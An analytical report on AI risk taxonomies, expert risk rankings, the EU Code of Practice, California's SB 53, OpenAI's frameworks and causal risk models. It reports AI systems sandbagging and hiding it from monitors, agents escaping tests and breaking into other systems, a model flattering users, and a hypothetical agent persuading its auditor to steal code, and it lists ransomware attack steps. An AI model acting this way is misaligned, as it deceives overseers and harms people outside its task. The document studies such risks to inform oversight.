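The team looked for documents that classify risks, rather than for risks directly. In April 2024 it searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. It then added references, citations and experts' suggestions, for a total of 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices put the most promising records first, and the team stopped after screening 7,945. It read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations raised the number of documents included to 74.

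To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors or places. The team excluded documents that covered a single kind of risk or weren't in English. The repository is therefore complete only in a limited sense, because it holds risks that general lists had already included.

The researchers copied each risk as it appeared in its source. They counted broad headings, such as "Privacy risks", as well as narrower subcategories. One researcher then coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

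AI CERTs, a certification provider, gives the count as 777 in 2024 and 1,612 in April 2025. The project's *Repository Update* (2025) reported another nine documents and about 200 categories, bringing the total above 1,700 that December. The count has more than doubled, mostly because the team has added documents, many of which describe the same dangers. The total includes 87 entries that the researchers set aside during coding because they did not fit the project's definition of a risk.

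### Seven domains

The team sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm they describe. It started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and changed it wherever entries did not fit. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% | 14% |
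| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality | 47% | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 73% | 16% |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
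| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 78% | 26% |

The subdomains include both harms, such as environmental harm, and causes of other harms, such as governance failure and competitive dynamics (a race that tempts developers to release unsafe systems). The taxonomy lists these causes and effects side by side without connecting them.

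Coding also removes some connections. Slattery and colleagues point out that AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and misuse, but they file each entry only under the subdomain that fits best.

### Three labels for a cause

The team also has a "causal taxonomy", which according to the project's *Repository Updates* (2024) "explains how, when, and why" the risks occur. It consists of three labels:

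- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or other.
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional, or other.
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or other.

"Other" covers mixed and unclear cases. One example is the risk that the complex software toolchain used to build language models could expose the finished models to threats. The researchers label its entity "other" because either a person or an AI could exploit the toolchain.

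An engineer would need to know much more, such as how a flaw enters the toolchain, how it reaches a model, and what an attacker could then do. The labels cannot record any of this. A flaw in a widely used software library could also be a common cause of different harms, such as leaked data in one product and unsafe behaviour in another, but the database does not link this entry to the entries on those harms.

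More definite labels help only a little. The most common combination, at 18% of entries, is a human acting intentionally after deployment. It covers both using a model to write fake news and using one to design a weapon, though these take different skills and call for different safeguards.

In the updated paper, Slattery and colleagues describe the causal taxonomy more modestly, as a record of how existing documents attribute risks. They acknowledge that the repository does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it lists scenarios but not their probabilities or the damage they would cause.

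### What the counts measure

Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, more than any other subdomain. Competitive dynamics appears in 21% and AI welfare in 3%. These figures measure how much attention list writers give each risk. A risk may be common in the documents because it is serious, because it already affects people, or because writers borrow from earlier lists. A newly recognised danger will appear in few documents, however serious it is.

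Some authors are also counted more than once. The 74 documents include three successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, and the first two each cover 13 subdomains, almost all of them the same. Treating the percentages as votes would therefore give this group three votes.

Counting entries instead of documents creates a different problem, because authors can split one hazard into many entries. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 60% of documents and toxic content in only 33%, but toxic content makes up 8% of entries and cyberattacks and weapons only 5%. The team coded about 1,500 entries by domain, so toxic content has roughly 120 entries from 24 documents, or five per document. Cyberattacks and weapons have about 75 entries from 43 documents, or fewer than two per document. Toxic content probably has more entries per document because authors list hate speech, violence, pornography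 and other kinds separately.

A single specialised paper can have a similar effect. Only five documents discuss multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, yet these risks make up 3% of entries, compared with 1% for competitive dynamics. One of the five, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues, covers no other subdomain. A funder who divided a budget by number of entries would spend more on multi-agent risks than on competitive dynamics, and more on toxic content than on weapons. Merging a few headings would shift that spending even though the dangers were the same.

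Slattery and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake. They note that the right balance of attention depends on evidence about the risks' frequency and severity, which they did not review. They treat low counts as possible gaps, which is more sensible, although documents may also rarely mention a risk because it is minor.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

The project then tried to establish which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing other people's answers and reasons. This study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier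 AI companies.

Each expert rated only the subdomains they knew about, out of the repository's 24. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. They rated each subdomain twice, first assuming that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI, and then assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the five most severe risks under the first assumption, with the repository's counts for comparison.

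| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 26% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21% | 1% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 60% | 5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 41% | 4% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 37% | 3% |

Only one of the five appears in more than half the documents, so the counts would have been a poor guide to the experts' views.

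The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Averaging the levels also hides large differences. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the average score to anyone concerned with extreme harm.

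The experts disagreed most about the probability of a catastrophe, though their typical severity scores were close to "substantial". The disagreement was especially sharp for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power. They agreed more about who was vulnerable. They reached consensus on 81% of cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable".

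All the experts could also choose up to three top concerns from the full list. The most common choice was cyberattacks and weapons (26.8% of experts), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top choice received only about twice the share expected by chance. Overreliance ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

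Different groups of people rated different risks, so differences in the severity scores may reflect the raters as well as the risks. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. People who work on a danger may worry about it more than others do, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

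The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If 18 such risks were independent, at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes tended to happen together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not measure this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. We can't work out the total chance from a ranking of separate risks without an account of the causes they share.

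The study does contain part of a diagnosis. A race between companies injures nobody directly, so the experts who rated competitive dynamics as severe must have counted the accidents and misuse it makes more likely. When the experts assumed practical safeguards, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study. This may mean they think the problem is tractable, but Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting score has more room to fall. They did not ask the experts which safeguards would work or what those safeguards would cost.

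### NIST's twelve risks

An organisation that uses AI needs a shorter list than the repository. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include help with chemical and biological weapons, confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), harmful bias, and flaws in components from suppliers.

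NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically and does not rank them. It suggests actions and tags each one with the risks it addresses, so a user can see where one action helps with several. As Saeri and colleagues note, NIST's general framework for AI risk says that organisations must triage because resources are finite. But the profile leaves users to decide what comes first.

In the repository's coding, the NIST document touches all seven domains but only 10 of the 24 subdomains. It has nothing under misalignment, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or concentration of power. Someone who tested the document against only the seven domains would miss these gaps.

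### The case for a long list

The repository's simplest use is as a checklist. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers go through the 24 subdomains during design reviews, before they deploy a system. A security specialist, for example, may never have thought about emotional dependence on a chatbot. Reviewers can quickly consider and reject a subdomain that doesn't apply, and record why.

The repository also provides a shared vocabulary. Without one, two organisations can agree to protect "privacy" when one means preventing a model from leaking its training data and the other means freedom from government surveillance. Common definitions also make it possible to compare many documents. The project's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes mapping more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, sectors and other concepts.

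Finally, a broad list exposes gaps in narrower ones. The typical document in the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all. When the repository first appeared, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks.

A long list also makes ranking possible. The Delphi experts could compare 24 risks only because somebody had already collected and defined them. Otherwise, they might have ranked only the dangers that first came to mind.

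The Tracked and Research Categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework show how the gap test works.

| Domain | Matching OpenAI categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | None |
| Privacy and security | None, though OpenAI requires security controls as a safeguard |
| Misinformation | None |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Biological and chemical; Cybersecurity; Nuclear and Radiological |
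| Human–computer interaction | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | None |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI self-improvement; Long-range Autonomy; Sandbagging; Autonomous Replication and Adaptation; Undermining Safeguards |

OpenAI's eight categories fall mainly into three of the repository's 24 subdomains: cyberattacks and weapons, misalignment, and dangerous capabilities. Five of the seven domains contain none of OpenAI's categories. Some of these gaps are easy to defend because OpenAI limited the framework to severe harm.

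Other gaps deserve an explanation. Concentration of power could be both severe and hard to reverse, and the experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe, though it may fail OpenAI's measurability criterion. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would fall under overreliance, another subdomain with no matching category.

The test is also much less likely to reveal a missing common cause than a missing topic. The repository has no subdomain for the failure of testing or monitoring, so Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards fall under headings that also cover other dangers from AI systems. If OpenAI deleted both categories, the table would have no new empty row, even though the framework would have lost two common causes.

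### The four questions

The repository includes any risk that a qualifying document lists, however unlikely or mild. The rule is clear, and readers can trace each entry to its source.

The database does not rank risks. The Delphi study ranks them, but its top five risks are nearly tied, and its experts disagreed most about catastrophes.

Neither project sets out causal pathways. The database labels each risk by who or what causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and when it occurs. The study collected experts' written reasons, some of which describe mechanisms, but its questions did not cover how one risk leads to another.

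The researchers do not run an AI company or a regulator, so the study's effect on decisions depends on who uses the results. Slattery told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". The experts' responses address the "who", since they gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but a developer that accepted this responsibility would still have to work out which safeguard to build first.

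## Risk lists set by law in the EU and California

Nobody has to act on the MIT repository, but the EU and California have written shorter lists of AI risks that carry legal weight. Developers therefore have less freedom to leave out a risk because they would rather work on others.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, but leaves the method largely open. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides a method. A company can sign this voluntary Code to show how it meets the Act, though signing does not prove that it complies.

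The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they said they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

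Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

To identify systemic risks, the company first compiles an open-ended list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power and animal welfare. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The company also considers six other characteristics, including speed, irreversibility and whether the risk can trigger other systemic risks.

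Whatever the search turns up, the company must also include four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

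The company then writes scenarios for each risk and models how that risk could come about. It must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so the duty should become more demanding as the field improves. However, the company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm. Together with the scenarios, these estimates make up Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, so the Code calls for an account of risk and not only of hazards. But the estimates can be very rough. One of the Code's examples is a risk matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, which has the problems Cox found in such matrices.

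To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It may use other criteria for a risk that doesn't suit tiers, but not for the four specified risks. It must also leave a safety margin, in case its tests underestimate the model or someone gets around the safeguards. It may proceed only if each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable.

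| Step | What the company must produce | List or causal reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Open identification | A filtered list of systemic risks | A list, with some reasoning about sources and knock-on effects |
| Specified risks | Four fixed entries | A list |
| Scenarios and modelling | Pathways to each harm | Causal reasoning, one risk at a time |
| Estimation | A probability and a severity for each risk | Scores, which can be rough |
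| Acceptance | A decision on each risk and on the total | Thresholds, plus a judgement about how the risks combine |
| Report after a serious incident | The chain of events and the root causes | Causal reasoning about one event |

Overall risk is the hardest to judge from a list, because a single failure, such as weak monitoring, could raise all four specified risks at once. The Code requires companies to judge overall risk but doesn't explain how, and it includes no step for finding shared causes.

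The Code does provide material for such a search by listing 37 possible sources of risk, including the ability to evade human oversight and poor infrastructure security. It keeps this list separate from the four specified risks, whereas the MIT taxonomy puts causes and harms side by side. Offensive cyber ability appears as both a source and a specified risk, which fits the earlier argument that it makes other catastrophes more likely. A company that worked out which sources contribute to which risks would soon see which sources recur, but the Code leaves that work to the company.

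Its most concrete requirement for causal analysis applies after an incident. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. It must later add a root cause analysis that covers safeguard failures, along with any patterns it has found in near misses.

### California's definition

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, takes a simpler approach than the EU's. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

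SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
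- evade the control of its developer or user.

These limits are far below those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's wording implies at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, which are 40 and 200 times as high.

But the three routes to harm don't include manipulation, and the requirement of a single incident excludes harm that builds up slowly. An attack on a power grid also seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model through every step, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight.

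A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, and how the developer reviews both before deployment or extensive internal use. It must also explain how the developer uses recognised standards and outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical incidents, enforces its own procedures and updates the framework. The tenth topic is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

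California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes their voluntary promises enforceable but also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The law sets no capability thresholds of its own and does not require causal pathways or probabilities.

The tenth matter is the closest SB 53 comes to a common cause, and the law's incident-reporting rules also address it. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report, three require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the amendments, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, so they evidently thought this kind of deception was worth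 reporting even before it hurt anyone.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both its framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It adopts California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion as examples of severe harm, so OpenAI now has two definitions of that term.

The wording of OpenAI's risk categories clearly shows their legal origin. OpenAI describes cyber risk in nearly the same terms as the EU Code, and it defines loss of control by combining the Code's language about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's list of crimes.

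| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked Category | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical |
| Cyber | Tracked Category | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Included under CBRN, but with no tiers of its own |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement is a Tracked Category; autonomy, sandbagging, replication and undermining safeguards are Research Categories | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
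| Harmful manipulation | Not included | No tiers; the approach is exploratory |

Of the four risks, manipulation gets the least attention. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now covers manipulation because the law requires it, but only with a definition and a few sentences of explanation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release addresses influence operations better than testing before release.

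That is reasonable for coordinated campaigns, which may be visible only when someone compares many accounts. It is less convincing for another of the Code's concerns, gradual influence that users cannot detect during a long conversation. Manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, so the Code also requires measurable tiers for it. OpenAI may define them in the full version that it must give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but little in its public account suggests that it will.

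Loss of control gets more serious treatment. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra often hid deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitor when told to, so it may already meet the monitoring part of Tier 2.

It is unclear what would happen if a model reached Tier 2. The Code asks signatories to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. OpenAI's public document lists safeguards in general terms and promises to match them to a model's capabilities, but it doesn't assign any to Tier 2. The law has still led OpenAI to set a threshold that its Preparedness Framework lacks.

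The Frontier Governance Framework looks mostly like a parallel document to the Preparedness Framework. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework, and the restrictions on Astra followed from the Preparedness Framework's Critical cyber threshold. Still, the new framework makes OpenAI answerable to regulators for risks that it had ranked lower or dropped, which could matter later even if it has not yet changed how OpenAI allocates staff or money.

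Anthropic deliberately keeps legal duties out of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This stops a growing legal list from diluting the policy, but it also means the law can cover a risk that has no threshold in the policy, such as cyberattacks, which California's definition includes.

### The first year of enforcement

California has little power to punish a developer that ignores its own safety framework. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

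ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law gives California no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by writers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere, takes a more favourable view. It presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules for a fast-changing technology, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own practices, has them disclose the evidence, and lets the state check their claims. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

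But the Carnegie writers treat several basic questions as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates its own development. The verification that "trust but verify" calls for is thus still mostly not in place. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, so neither is now disinterested, though both did this work before taking those jobs.

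California may go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, and emergency shutdown. Moses adds that no California law yet sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

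The EU has moved faster since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used these powers that month, to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

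The Commission's first requests to developers covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. These safeguards apply to many risks, and if they failed, several of the four specified risks would get worse, so the AI Office was probably right to start with them instead of working through the risks one by one.

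In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act may not apply to either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers risk assessment during testing. The Code asks signatories to assess risk throughout development, including before a model goes on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not enforce the Act at the stage when these agents escaped.

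### Comparability and form-filling

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that developers were already publishing frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Reporting is indeed inconsistent, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define the harms their frameworks cover differently. A common definition at least lets a regulator compare the three companies' answers to the same question.

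Fixed lists are also easier to enforce. A company that writes its own criteria can drop a risk from its framework by changing them, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Under the EU Code, officials can check whether a signatory has assessed manipulation without first persuading the company that it matters.

The objection to fixed lists is that they reward form-filling, since a company can cover every heading without learning which danger is worst. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation supports this worry. Moses complains that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves, and that their risk reports tend to underestimate threats and omit important information.

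Official guidance can encourage the habit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns one measure of the Code into a detailed checklist. The measure requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Clear ownership is useful, particularly for work that several teams rely on, such as monitoring. But a company could assign all four responsibilities as required and still put its best people on the wrong risk.

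The Code has some safeguards against empty answers. A signatory must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to hide poor testing behind a good summary.

These rules help only if somebody reads the submissions critically. The Code's drafters recognized this in 2025, when they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and assign some staff to follow frontier AI development. It is encouraging that the AI Office did not settle for the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, although this came after two widely reported incidents.

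### The four questions

The EU requires an open-ended search for risks and adds four named ones, so its list is broad but does not depend entirely on a company's judgement. California covers only risks that exceed its numerical thresholds and arise in one of three ways. Its rule is easier to apply but excludes manipulation and harm that develops slowly.

The EU gives all its specified risks the same status, and California does the same with its three routes. The Code's timetable for reporting incidents comes closest to a ranking. It puts disruption of infrastructure first, followed by cybersecurity breaches, deaths and then other serious harm. That order probably reflects how quickly officials need to respond, since a death is not a lesser harm than a breach.

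The EU Code and California's SB 53 differ most on causal pathways. Signatories of the Code must model how each risk could arise and investigate root causes after a serious incident. SB 53 requires thresholds and safeguards but leaves the reasoning behind them to the developer. Both mention evasion of oversight, but neither requires a company to work out how many of its other risks would grow if oversight failed.

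A signatory of the Code is not supposed to proceed if a risk is unacceptable, which is a stronger rule than anything in SB 53. But the rule applies equally to every systemic risk, so it doesn't help a company decide which one to reduce first. The AI Office came closer to setting priorities when it chose what to ask about, and it could do more by asking signatories which of their safeguards protect against several risks at once.

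## Causal risk models built by outside researchers

Under the EU Code, companies must model how each systemic risk could arise, but they can decide how much detail to include. Outside researchers have gone further than most companies. Simon Mylius mapped who controls what inside an AI company. The research organisation SaferAI estimated the probability of each step in a cyberattack. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI separated what a model can do from who uses it and where.

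### Tracing failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method used in aviation, rail and car manufacturing. Fault trees usually trace a disaster to failures, while STPA also covers disasters in which every part works as designed but people, software and organisations do not keep one another within safe limits. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted the method to AI systems in general, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a frontier AI company.

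The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what can give commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Find the reasons why that might happen.

Mylius borrowed a scenario that Korbak and colleagues had used to sketch a safety case. In it, an AI agent that may not be trustworthy does research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. Automated monitors and a human auditor check its work, and a safety team can shut it down. The loss to avoid is the theft of the company's code. Mylius worked through four examples in detail.

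| What goes wrong | Some of the causes Mylius found |
|---|---|
| The safety team notices an attempted leak but shuts the agent down too late | Managers want the research finished; security staff lack the authority to insist |
| The human auditor approves suspicious work | The agent persuades the auditor, who deals with it repeatedly; nobody checks the auditor's decision |
| A reset fails to erase the agent's memory | The software has a bug; nothing confirms that the reset worked |
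| The agent uses its permitted access for a purpose nobody foresaw | The permissions are too broad; the designers assumed it would use them only for its task |

A list of risk categories would probably put all four under one heading, such as loss of control. Even a fairly specific category misses some of the causes. For example, OpenAI's Undermining Safeguards category covers a model that deceives its overseers, but not security staff who have no power to stop the model.

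The auditor example is also a concrete case of Mowshowitz's worry about models that win over their overseers. In it, a model's persuasiveness weakens a safeguard and so makes theft easier.

STPA can also help find common causes, because the analyst records which hazards each dangerous command could lead to. Mylius lists 18 hazards. A late shutdown contributes to 12 of them, and so does a failed reset. A company might reasonably start with these two, although STPA gives no probabilities and both failures could be rare.

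The demonstration is a weak test of the method. The company was hypothetical, and Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so its gaps were easy to find. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. But frontier companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts without describing any systematic method, which makes it hard to check what the companies have overlooked.

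### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI models risk numerically. Companies that rely on capability thresholds do not usually measure how much risk a model adds or how much their safeguards remove. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the added risk for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

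Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, industry reports and past cases. They then estimated how AI would change them. They measured AI's ability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. For example, an expert might have to estimate how likely a step would be to succeed if the attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder.

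Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small and medium-sized companies. A full set of answers required about 50 estimates from each expert. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to play five different security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

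The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each quantity has a range of possible values, some more probable than others. A computer picks a value for each quantity, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible results.

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, most in phishing. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

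In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. The language model reasoned that current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean from a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b* as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. Values of 1, 10 and 40 give a mean of 13.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10 and expected harm falls by about a quarter.

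The language model's estimates also tended to be lower than people's. In the scenario that both assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply, and the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine results may therefore be too low, though the human experts could also be wrong.

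AI has improved greatly since then. OpenAI's Astra, for instance, has reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, so the estimates for the hypothetical stronger AI are probably closer to the present situation. But they cannot stay useful for long, because once models solve every task in a benchmark, the score no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one.

### One attack, step by step

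The ransomware scenario shows why it matters which step AI helps with. The table gives Murray and colleagues' estimates without AI, leaving out two preparatory steps that they assume always succeed. The last column shows how much the chance of a complete attack would rise if AI raised only that step's chance of success by ten percentage points.

| Step | Most likely probability | Range | Rise from ten more points |
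|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% | 17% |
| Running code | 50% | 20–90% | 20% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 25–90% | 14% |
| Finding important systems | 85% | 70–95% | 12% |
| Reaching other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 15% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% | 11% |
| Keeping contact | 90% | 80–100% | 11% |
| Copying data out | 85% | 70–90% | 12% |
| Disrupting the victim | 80% | 60–90% | 13% |
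| Obtaining payment | 30% | 15–50% | 33% |

The attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability is the product of the ten:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.30 ≈ 0.019

Murray and colleagues' most likely estimates are that there are 10 criminal groups of this type and that each makes 200 attempts a year. At a success rate of 1.9%, these 2,000 attempts would lead to about 38 ransom payments a year.

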